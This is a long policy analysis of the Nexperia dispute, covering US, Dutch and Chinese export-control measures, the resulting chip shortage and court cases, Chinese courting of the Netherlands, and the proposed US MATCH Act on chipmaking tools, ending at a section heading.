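Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips (known as legacy chips) for cars, consumer electronics and telecommunications. Its factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, one plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70 per cent of shipments, the head of Nexperia's Chinese arm said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

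Karremans (2025), then the Dutch economic affairs minister, gave parliament a history of the case in a later letter with the same title. The Dutch chip company NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, acquired a majority in December 2019. Other European governments grew wary. Britain forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Newport, and Germany excluded the company from subsidy programmes. Nexperia approached the Dutch ministry about these security concerns in late 2023. From July 2025 the ministry also talked to Chinese officials, because some possible solutions needed Beijing's consent.

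### The American ownership rule

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List on 2 December 2024, as Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes. The listing did not affect Nexperia at first, because the restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its legally separate foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the agency changed this because listed companies could set up new firms to buy what they could not buy themselves, and BIS had to find and list each one.

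The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It works like this:

1. Add up the shares that listed companies own in a foreign firm, directly or through other firms.
2. If the total is at least 50 per cent, the firm comes under Entity List restrictions automatically.
3. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. A firm that is 35 per cent owned by one listed company and 15 per cent by another gets the harsher treatment of the two.
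4. Any firm that is at least half owned by such a firm is restricted too.

Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, suppliers now needed a licence to sell Nexperia any goods under American jurisdiction. A temporary licence allowed some transactions with newly restricted firms until 28 November. Nexperia could also ask for an exclusion, but a committee of several American departments would have to approve it unanimously. BIS expected the Entity List changes to add about 170 licence applications a year, which seems a modest burden. It did not estimate how allied governments or China might respond.

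### The Dutch order and the Chinese ban

Karremans' timeline shows how quickly the dispute escalated in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The Dutch ministry receives the first reports of misconduct at Nexperia |
| 25 September | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | The American ownership rule takes effect |
| 30 September | Karremans issues an emergency order |
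| 1 October | Several Nexperia directors take the company to court |
| 2 October | The court provisionally suspends the chief executive |
| 4 October | China announces an export control on Nexperia, effective the same day |
| 6–7 October | The court hears the case, then confirms the suspension and puts the shares under an administrator |
| 1 November | A White House fact sheet mentions talks with China on restoring supplies |
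| 19 November | Karremans suspends the order |

The reports concerned Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said that he was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company he largely owned, and that he planned to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The order allowed him to block decisions that would damage Nexperia's production capacity or know-how. It did not transfer ownership, and ordinary production and exports were meant to continue.

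The court case was legally separate. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, found reasons to doubt Zhang's management, including conflicts of interest, risks to the company's finances and improper attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors. In practice, the two proceedings were not entirely independent. The Dutch state joined the case and supported the directors' requests, according to Karremans's written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025).

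Beijing said the Netherlands had used the 1952 law unlawfully. Wingtech, which had paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia, lost most of its voting rights and had its chief executive suspended within a week. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech's lawyers said the Dutch move had blindsided the company. They described Zhang as a successful businessman trying to steer Nexperia through difficult geopolitics. Wingtech has since accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors.

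### The shortage and the way out

China's measure required a licence for every delivery from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and uncertainty about the procedure and long waits made it work much like a ban. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo were warning that factories might close. According to Just Auto, the European carmakers' association said that stocks could run out within weeks, while approving substitute chips and producing more of them would take several months.

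Karremans spoke to China's commerce minister on 21 October, but the first announcement of relief came after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month. China promised to let supplies from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume, and companies could apply for exemptions from the export control. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended its ownership rule.

The Dutch order was still in force, but Bloomberg reported on 7 November that The Hague was ready to drop it if supplies resumed, according to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Dutch officials visited Beijing on 18 and 19 November, and Karremans suspended the order on the 19th. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension "a constructive step" and describes China's measures to restore supply as "a show of goodwill".

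The Dutch government held the order in reserve, and Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production equipment or know-how between its sites. China also kept its export control but granted licences under it. Reuters journalists Sterling and Meijer reported that shortages were still affecting carmakers in February 2026.

### A company in two halves

The agreements between governments did not reunite the company. The Dutch head office had lost control of the Chinese plants in October 2025, and in December Karremans was still trying to arrange guarantees that the Chinese side would pay for European wafers and the Dutch side would deliver them.

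On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* mentions signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". If the investigators confirm this, the American restrictions helped cause the crisis before they applied to Nexperia. The court stressed that it was not ruling on the minister's order, so its decision does not show that Karremans was right to intervene.

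The Chinese arm has since found other sources of wafers and restarted work at Dongguan, while the Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. This undermines one of Karremans' main aims, which was to keep Europe making the wafers and Asia packaging them so that neither could easily cut off the other. Europe has kept its wafer factories, but the Chinese plants now depend on them less.

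In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its management in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and in August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

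On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The dispute has badly damaged Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

### Why the suspended rule still matters

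The suspension of the American ownership rule runs until 10 January 2027. BIS extended it without considering the public comments on the rule, leaving those for later rulemaking. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that decision to the latest trade talks with Washington. Nexperia's exposure to the American rule therefore depends on negotiations between the United States and China.

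If the American rule returned, the Dutch court's measures would probably not protect Nexperia. The rule is based on ownership, and the court says the shares still belong to Wingtech's holding company, even though the administrator controls the votes. Nexperia would need an exclusion or a different owner.

The court-appointed managers now have permission to look for investors. According to Wingtech, they proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies but only a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. That would put Wingtech's stake in the non-Chinese business below the 50 per cent threshold, although BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign. Wingtech calls the proposal expropriation. The managers deny trying to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). But they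 argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business because of export controls in several major countries. The American rule therefore affects who can realistically own Nexperia even while the rule is suspended.

### Was it a wedge?

By the three tests for recognising a wedge, China's response was retaliation followed by bargaining rather than an attempt to divide the allies. China treated the Netherlands differently from other allies because of how the Dutch had treated a Chinese-owned company. It acted four days after the Dutch order and two days after the court suspended Zhang, which also fits retaliation. Its demand concerned Nexperia itself, and nothing public suggests that it asked the Dutch to distance themselves from Washington or relax their controls on ASML in return for relief.

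Tan (see below) thinks China was probably responding to the American rule. The Dutch government instead said in written answers that its own order led to the Chinese measure. The Dutch explanation fits better, because China's control was specific to Nexperia, while the American rule affected subsidiaries of listed companies everywhere. China's much broader controls of 9 October look more like a response to Washington.

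Beijing let Trump announce the relief first, which also makes little sense if it wanted to draw the Netherlands away from the United States. It could have offered the Dutch a separate deal and taken the credit. Trump's announcement showed the Dutch that American help was useful, but also that their supply of chips could become one item in a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

The Dutch claim to have acted independently is mostly convincing, but American pressure was part of the background. In a Tweede Kamer debate (*Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*), the opposition politician Laurens Dassen said that American officials had warned Karremans in June 2025 that Zhang had no future at the company. Court documents indicate that Dutch officials told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed him. But the ministry's concerns predated the rule, and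 it made its decision in principle after new reports about Zhang's conduct. Karremans says the evidence was overwhelming but has not published it, citing national security.

### Allied coordination or a Dutch mistake

Noah Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws a lesson about alliances. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, argues that national controls leave allies to face retaliation alone, and that allies who bear the costs without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. The argument has three practical parts:

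- **A joint trigger.** If China cut off Nexperia's chips, the allies would together restrict goods that China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools, chemicals for industry and aircraft components.
- **Joint investment.** Allies would share the cost of packaging plants outside China, so that the first country to move production would not bear it alone.
- **Advance information.** Governments would tell one another about planned controls, work out how China might retaliate and prepare a response.

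Tan notes that the United States and the EU each buy 15 to 16 per cent of China's exports, so together they could threaten far more than the Netherlands could. But the trigger would work only if every member took part, and Tan's list shows why that is hard. Germany's carmakers would already be short of chips, and its machine-tool makers would then lose Chinese orders as well.

The case also does not fully fit Tan's argument. In Tan's scenario, the Dutch order is a step to comply with American restrictions, but the Dutch say they were protecting European production from Zhang. Allies might readily defend a partner that China had punished for enforcing a common control, but they would have less reason to defend every national decision about a Chinese-owned company, especially one they had not known about.

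Critics in the Netherlands argue that Karremans acted too soon. Appels (2025), in *Ingreep bij Nexperia lijkt paniekvoetbal tegen de achtergrond van de geopolitieke strijd*, likened the intervention to panicky football. In the December debate, the opposition politician Tom van der Lee asked why Karremans had not waited for the court, which suspended Zhang a day after the directors applied. The minister could still have issued the order if the ruling had disappointed him. On this view, the government created a diplomatic crisis to do something a company court could have done more quietly, and the order would have been unnecessary even with better coordination among allies.

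Karremans replied that he had no assurance the directors would go to court, and that they could have withdrawn the case at any time. The court usually took weeks to suspend a director and had never before done so this quickly. This is a fair defence of the decision on 30 September, but a less persuasive reason to keep the order for seven more weeks. Karremans argued, however, that the court protected the company's interests and not the public's.

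The order also had a practical weakness, because it relied on the Dutch head office's control over its foreign subsidiaries, and the head office lost that control in China within weeks. But waiting for the court might not have avoided retaliation. The court took more from the owner than the order did when it suspended Zhang and removed Wingtech's votes, and the company stayed divided after Karremans suspended the order. The critics are probably right that he underestimated the Chinese response, but they cannot show that China would have responded more mildly to the court's measures alone.

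### What preparation could have changed

Agreeing with the Dutch on Nexperia's treatment before the United States published its rule would have helped more than extra notice alone. Tan writes that Dutch officials knew about the rule in advance, but that Washington presented it "more as a ransom note" for Zhang's removal than as an attempt to coordinate. With an agreement in place, BIS could have excluded Nexperia from the rule, with conditions to keep technology from reaching Wingtech. That would have removed one source of pressure on the company, though not the Dutch concerns about Zhang's dealings.

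The Dutch told Germany and Britain about the order only on the day they issued it, and the European Commission soon afterwards. Karremans feared that telling more people beforehand would prompt the transfers he wanted to stop. Even if he had called every European capital on 25 September, they would have had only nine days before China acted, which was enough time to agree on a common message and warn Beijing, but not to approve replacement chips.

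A joint response would have needed preparation long before September. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument provided a legal basis, but for a threat to be credible, governments also had to agree in advance which Chinese actions would trigger a response. Once factories were running out of chips, negotiating was the quickest way to restore supplies. Threatening new restrictions could have strengthened Europe's position, or it could have prolonged the shortage, particularly since China could also withhold rare earths.

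Larger stocks would have helped more reliably, whatever provoked China. Forty-six days passed between the Chinese measure on 4 October and Karremans' report on 19 November that Beijing seemed to be granting licences. A carmaker with two months of Nexperia chips could have kept working throughout, and its government would have been under less pressure to settle quickly. Two months would not have covered shortages that continued into February. But the chips are cheap, and storing more of them would cost far less than stopping a car factory.

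## Market access and the appeal to European independence

In July 2026, nine months after China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Beijing to repair relations. Li (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission* that he told Reuters both sides wanted "a clean break" from the earlier friction. This time China used gentler methods, offering business and high-level attention to the Dutch while its officials and newspapers urged Europeans to decide for themselves how to trade with China.

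### What China has to offer

Washington can offer its allies protection and access to the American market, but only Beijing can offer them access to the Chinese market. Chinese customers paid ASML €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29.1 per cent of its total sales, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). The often-quoted share of 33 per cent appears to include machines but not services. Over three years ASML earned €27 billion in China, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026).

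These sales are a weak reward because Chinese manufacturers want the machines anyway, and the additional machines they want most are the ones the Dutch restrict.

China has other rewards that require less of it. It can approve a food import or lower a tariff, and its companies can build a factory where a government wants jobs. Sometimes China only has to lift a burden it imposed. In 2025 it put five-year tariffs on European brandy, mostly French cognac, and then exempted some producers that agreed to a minimum price, according to OSW's *Dialogue from a position of strength*, a study of China's policy towards the EU.

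China gives up even less when it grants a meeting with a senior leader. The EU-China summit of July 2025 took place in Beijing instead of Brussels because Xi was reluctant to travel, and it lasted one day instead of two. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, received a warmer welcome in November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges joint efforts with Netherlands* (2026) reports that he met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Communist Party's highest body.

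The United States also competes for these governments' support by offering relief from its own measures. Cheung, Simón and Tercovich (2026) note in *Trump, Uncertainty, and China's Anti-Alliance Strategy* that Trump has offered partners lower tariffs in return for a harder line on China.

### The Dutch visits to Beijing

Seventeen business executives, including representatives of ASML and the chipmaker NXP, were due to accompany Sjoerdsma in July, according to *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* (Xu, 2026). An anonymous source told Xu that the executives had agreed to go only if he did not raise human rights or arms sales to Taiwan. As a member of parliament, Sjoerdsma had called for Dutch arms sales to Taiwan, and China had sanctioned him for criticising alleged abuses in Xinjiang.

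If the source is right, the condition came from Dutch companies, not Beijing. Market access can influence a government without an offer from Beijing, because companies that fear losing that access ask ministers to keep quiet. But the reported condition did not cover export controls.

In Beijing, the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, invited Dutch companies to invest and offered cooperation in advanced manufacturing, innovation, green technology and services. In return he asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies, stable chip supply chains and help in settling company disputes. The supply chain request could be a polite reference to ASML's export licences, but it applied just as well to Nexperia. Wang also hoped the Dutch would play "a positive and constructive role within the EU".

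Export controls came up more directly in November. On 5 November, officials held the ninth meeting of a Dutch-Chinese export control dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Zhang's *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026). On 25 November, Berendsen held talks with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the two governments issued the *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (Government.nl, 2026). The declaration reaffirms the importance of these consultations and of contacts on semiconductor technology, but includes no licence, purchase or investment. The Netherlands also reaffirmed its One China policy, which matters to Beijing for reasons unrelated to chips.

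The export control dialogue may matter more than the declaration. China wants chipmaking machines and parts, and Dutch companies want rare earths, so officials could in principle agree to grant each other more export licences without announcing it. If the Dutch approved more sales to China as a result, this would be disalignment. There is no evidence that they have. Monthly figures on licence approvals by type of machine would make such a deal easier to detect.

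### What other governments received

The table compares the Dutch talks with three other cases. OSW is the source for Spain and France.

| Country | What China gave or offered | What China wanted | Link to export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2024–2025 | Market access for pork stomachs and cherries | A softer EU line on Chinese electric cars | None reported |
| France, 2025 | Exemptions from the brandy tariffs | A minimum price, and a softer line on electric cars | None reported |
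| Canada, January 2026 | A lower tariff on canola seed | A lower tariff on electric cars | None reported |
| Netherlands, July–November 2026 | Investment opportunities, cooperation and high-level talks | Fair treatment of Chinese firms, stable chip supplies and help in the EU | Both sides reaffirmed consultations |

Most entries in the table concern cars. China may have asked for more in private, but the public record suggests that it uses market access mainly to protect its own exports, which would be ordinary bargaining rather than an attempt to divide the allies.

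OSW presents Spain's abstention in the October 2024 EU vote on the car tariffs as a result of China's mixture of pressure and rewards. China opened an investigation into European pork before the vote. The rewards fit this explanation less well, because Spain and China seem to have signed the food agreements only in April 2025, when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez visited Beijing. The agreements could have been a delayed reward for the abstention, or China could simply have been courting a government that was already friendly.

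In August 2026 *Global Times* presented the Canadian deal as an example for the Dutch in a commentary headlined "If US targets ASML, Netherlands should learn from Canada". But Canada had made concessions on cars in return for concessions on canola. The Dutch would give up much more by following its example, because their lithography controls affect China's ability to make advanced chips.

### Why China deals with capitals separately

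The EU has a common list of dual-use items, but national officials decide on licences. China therefore needs to persuade only the Dutch government if it wants an ASML machine. For other EU decisions, the number of governments China would have to win over depends on the voting rules.

| EU decision | Who decides | What China would need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for an ASML machine | The Dutch government | The Netherlands |
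| Sanctions and joint foreign policy positions | All 27 governments, unanimously | One government, to block |
| Use of the Anti-Coercion Instrument | At least 15 governments with 65% of the EU's population | Four governments with more than 35% of the population, to block |
| Extra tariffs on subsidised imports | The European Commission, unless a qualified majority objects | 15 governments with 65% of the population, to block |

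OSW names Germany, France and Spain as the countries China concentrates on. Together they have about 45 per cent of the EU's population, so with any fourth government they could stop the EU from using its Anti-Coercion Instrument against China. The car tariffs were much harder to stop because that required a majority to vote against them, so Spain's abstention did not help China.

The unanimity rule should give China its easiest opportunities, but China has not always been able to use them. The EU's July 2026 sanctions on Chinese companies needed every member government's consent, and none of the governments China had courted vetoed them.

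China also hopes friendly governments will speak for it in Brussels. Wang Yi called the Netherlands a "gateway" for cooperation between China and Europe and asked it to help improve China's relations with the whole EU. China also deals with the EU directly, and in July 2026 its Commerce Ministry reported progress in a separate export control dialogue with the bloc, according to China Daily's *China-EU talks yield progress in Brussels* (2026).

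Cheung and colleagues argue that Europeans who expect Washington to make its own deal with Beijing feel pressure to get theirs first. They cite the investment agreement that China and the EU concluded in principle in December 2020, which gained support because the first Trump administration was also pursuing a trade deal. But in March 2021 China sanctioned members of the European Parliament in response to EU sanctions over Xinjiang, and the Parliament froze the agreement. China lifted sanctions on parliamentarians in 2025, but by then it was restricting rare earth exports.

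### The argument for European independence

Chinese officials and state media make three main claims to Europeans. The first is that American export rules harm allies by reaching into their territory, which Chinese officials call "long-arm jurisdiction". In June 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls and disrupting global chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that when the United States restricted remote access to AI chips in November, the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

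China's own export controls weaken this complaint, since they also reach foreign companies. A Dutch manufacturer could reasonably object to both countries' rules.

The second claim is about strategic autonomy, the EU's term for the ability to act without depending on others. Chinese commentators argue that an autonomous Europe would set its China policy independently of Washington. Experts whom Zhang interviewed said that the Netherlands should consider cooperation with China from the standpoint of its own needs "rather than the perspective of the US or transatlantic alliance". This comes close to asking a US ally to distance itself from Washington, which would be the strongest sign of a wedge strategy. But the speakers were academics quoted in a party newspaper, and they mentioned no reward for following their advice.

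Chinese officials have called for European independence, but at the July 2025 summit Premier Li Qiang also called cooperation with China "the only correct choice", according to OSW. It is hard to see how Europe would be more autonomous if it had only one acceptable option.

The third claim is that export controls only speed up Chinese self-reliance. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's academy, says in Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, that further restrictions would give Chinese companies stronger incentives to overcome their technical bottlenecks. ASML's managers make the same argument. But if controls did nothing except strengthen China, Beijing would have little reason to oppose them. A more defensible claim is that controls hurt China now and may help its toolmakers later. Europeans would then have to weigh delaying China by several years against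 eventually losing a market, a choice Chinese commentators rarely present.

### The quarrel over the MATCH Act in Chinese media

The MATCH Act, an American bill, gave Chinese journalists much to write about in November and December 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools before Washington imposed them. The Dutch government's basic objection is that it should decide on Dutch exports itself.

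Much of the Chinese reporting was accurate. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament, "Nederland laat zich niet de wet voorschrijven" (roughly, the Netherlands will not be dictated to), according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) translated this as "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua's earlier *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) also included his narrower complaint that the bill covers technology that cannot be used to make AI chips.

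The distortion came mainly from selective quotation and commentary. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe shared the goal of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chen quoted the whole sentence in *Global Times* on 3 December. The next day People's Daily Online printed only the second half, which made a disagreement about how allies should set joint controls read like opposition to the controls themselves.

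The Chinese experts drew broader conclusions than the ministers. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that American pressure had eroded trust and fed resentment among partners. Jian Junbo, also of Fudan, told Ma that the bill reflected a pursuit of technological "hegemony". The Dutch were more careful. In June, Sjoerdsma had told reporters in Washington that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", and that the Netherlands was already working closely with the Americans to keep technology out of the wrong hands. In its letter to Congress, the Dutch parliament recalled a long history of good relations and warned against replacing partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026).

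One Dutch argument can also support tighter controls. Sjoerdsma pointed out that Washington allows some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding more from its allies. "That doesn't add up", he said. Ma rightly presents this as evidence of an American double standard, but the United States could remove the inconsistency by selling China fewer chips, which Beijing would not welcome.

China's Commerce Ministry had warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the bill became law. A Dutch reader could take the articles both as sympathy and as a reminder that complying with Washington might bring retaliation.

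### Repeating a grievance or creating one

The order of events suggests that China repeated this grievance. The Dutch were already unhappy about American jurisdiction over two ASML models in 2023, and their ministers had gone to Washington twice about the MATCH Act by June 2026. On 18 November a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Chinese articles on the parliamentary debate and Šefčovič's remarks came afterwards and quoted them.

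Cheung and colleagues think China's strategy is to pick out and repeat Western criticism of Trump, because an argument that began in an allied parliament is harder to dismiss as propaganda. They expect hesitation and drift rather than an open break between Europe and the United States. This resembles soft wedging, in which a state tries to divide allies by using words to keep an existing quarrel alive.

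Their account is plausible but difficult to test. They include cases in which Beijing merely observes a quarrel, so almost any dispute between allies could count as a Chinese success. Their evidence is also stronger for Taiwan, where officials and experts describe Chinese contacts using American unreliability as an argument. For Europe, they mainly describe general expressions of sympathy from senior Chinese diplomats.

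Shared wording alone is poor evidence of influence, since two governments can oppose the same law for different reasons. Better evidence would be a Dutch minister adopting an argument previously found only in Chinese sources, or officials testifying that a Chinese offer had changed a decision. A rise in licence approvals after a visit would also suggest influence if the machines and buyers had stayed the same. Japan is a useful comparison because the bill would affect its toolmakers too, but China has punished Japan while courting the Netherlands. If Japan objected to the bill as strongly as the Netherlands, Chinese courtship would be a weak explanation for the Dutch position.

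None of these signs is publicly visible in the Dutch case. The record shows at most that China gave a Dutch complaint more publicity. It is unclear how many Dutch politicians noticed the coverage in *Global Times*, and they had little need of it to learn what their own trade minister had said.

### Why the appeal has limits

Complaints about American pressure are often correct. The MATCH Act would apply American restrictions to Dutch machines without Dutch consent, and ASML would lose business. Rejecting these complaints because Chinese media repeat them would be a mistake and would help Beijing by making Washington look unwilling to listen. An ally can refuse an export licence even if it agrees with China about who should make that decision.

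European distrust of China has separate causes. OSW lists Chinese support for Russia's war against Ukraine and an industrial policy that pushes surplus goods onto foreign markets. It does not expect Beijing to give way on either. In its view, China's leaders fear that a Russian defeat would expose them to more NATO pressure, and weak demand at home makes exports essential. OSW wrote in autumn 2025 that China's charm offensive was fading and its coercion growing. The Dutch visits of 2026 were friendlier than that assessment would suggest, but they did not settle the disputes over Russia or subsidies.

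Dutch analysts also see market access itself as a risk. According to TechNews' *中國鎖定荷蘭主要戰略產業，荷智庫點名 ASML、恩智浦成施壓對象* (2026), a report by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies found that China uses economic pressure and espionage to make strategic Dutch industries dependent. The report named ASML as a target, and its findings became public about a week after Sjoerdsma's July visit.

Policy in 2026 moved towards European independence more than towards China. The Netherlands joined an American-led chip pact in June while lobbying against the MATCH Act, according to DutchNews. It also kept its controls on ASML. The EU imposed its new sanctions on Chinese companies in July. But by late November the Dutch government was also considering European countermeasures against the United States if the bill passed, according to Ma, citing Reuters. France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available.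 On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a letter to Congress and said Europeans must be able to decide their own economic future, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

This may still suit Beijing. OSW believes China's main political aim in Europe is to neutralise it in the rivalry with the United States, which does not require Europeans to like or trust China. But a Europe that makes its own decisions can also keep or tighten its controls without American pressure. After his talks in Beijing, Berendsen said he had stressed Dutch authority over Dutch export controls, according to Nieuws.nl's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China* (2026). *Global Times* reported a similar remark as resistance to Washington, but it applies equally to Chinese requests for looser rules.

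## American pressure on allies and the MATCH Act

In late 2026 the loudest quarrel over chip controls was between the Netherlands and the United States. It is easy to argue that Washington divides the coalition more than Beijing does, in the sense of causing more anger and distrust. But allied controls have usually tightened after American pressure, as the Dutch ones did over EUV machines in 2019 and two older ASML models in 2024, so the record doesn't suggest that Washington gets allies to sell China more of the restricted machines. The MATCH Act would turn this kind of pressure into a legal duty with a deadline.

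### What the bill requires

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a rewrite dated 20 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time and names fewer Chinese companies.

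| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House rewrite, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension, once | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
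| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, and Hua Hong is a contract chipmaker like SMIC.

Under the rewrite, the process would run like this, counting from the day the bill became law:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments review which chipmaking tools and which Chinese factories need controls. Diplomats meanwhile start asking allied governments to adopt the same ones.
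2. By day 120, the departments report to Congress on the talks, including which countries have not matched and what further incentives might persuade them.
3. By day 240, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matched or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. Unless every country has matched, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to tools from the countries on the list.

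A tool counts as a "key chokepoint" if China and other countries of concern do not make it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate bill, Chinese production is sufficient if it could meet 75 per cent of demand from the countries of concern, and a Chinese tool is comparable if chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use it. For example, if the countries of concern needed 100 cleaning machines, the machine would be a key chokepoint if Chinese firms could supply only 70 equally good ones, but not if they could supply 80.

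The first two texts automatically cover all immersion DUV machines and certain etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes an amendment that left DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban. The 20 April text is broader than that, since it also includes two whole categories of the American control list and any tool that already faces a presumption of denial for China.

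The original House bill would also have covered any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of the five chipmakers or with a Chinese toolmaker. Its preamble names ten such toolmakers. The rewrite drops the clause on partners and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it still covers any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips and every plant of a Chinese toolmaker. All three texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

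### What counts as matching

An ally must restrict chokepoint tools for the whole of China and require licences for almost anything sold to the listed factories, with officials refusing applications by default. Both sets of rules may differ in form from the American ones if they have "the same practical effect". For example, the Netherlands could keep its case-by-case wording if it refused nearly every application, but a Dutch presumption of denial with frequent exceptions would not qualify.

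The second test would probably require the larger change. The Dutch measure is a list of machines, whereas the bill also calls for controls on particular buyers, covering any item that is or could be subject to American law, including foreign goods containing a chip made with American technology. One clause of the Senate text goes further and calls on allies to control "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment", omitting the word "covered". The omission looks like a drafting error, but a Dutch lawyer would want it corrected.

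If an ally does not match American controls, the Commerce Department can claim direct authority over that ally's tools, much as it already does for some goods under the foreign direct product rule. It can also restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components, or remove the exemptions that Japan and the Netherlands now have. Under the rewritten bill, officials are to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers explaining the rules and penalties.

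Under the House texts, one ally's refusal could affect companies from another, because the licence requirement for servicing is not limited to companies from the countries on the list. Read literally, the texts could require a Japanese company to get an American licence for repairs at SMIC because the Netherlands had failed to match American controls, even if Japan had complied. The Senate bill avoids this by judging each country separately. It also requires officials to certify, before they act against a country, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm American security.

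An ally that matches late can have the American controls lifted. But under the rewrite, Washington would then monitor the ally and reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that it had materially weakened its rules, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". This clause is aimed at allies that weaken their controls by quietly approving licences. It also means American officials would judge Dutch licensing decisions even after the Netherlands had complied.

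### From April to the defence bill

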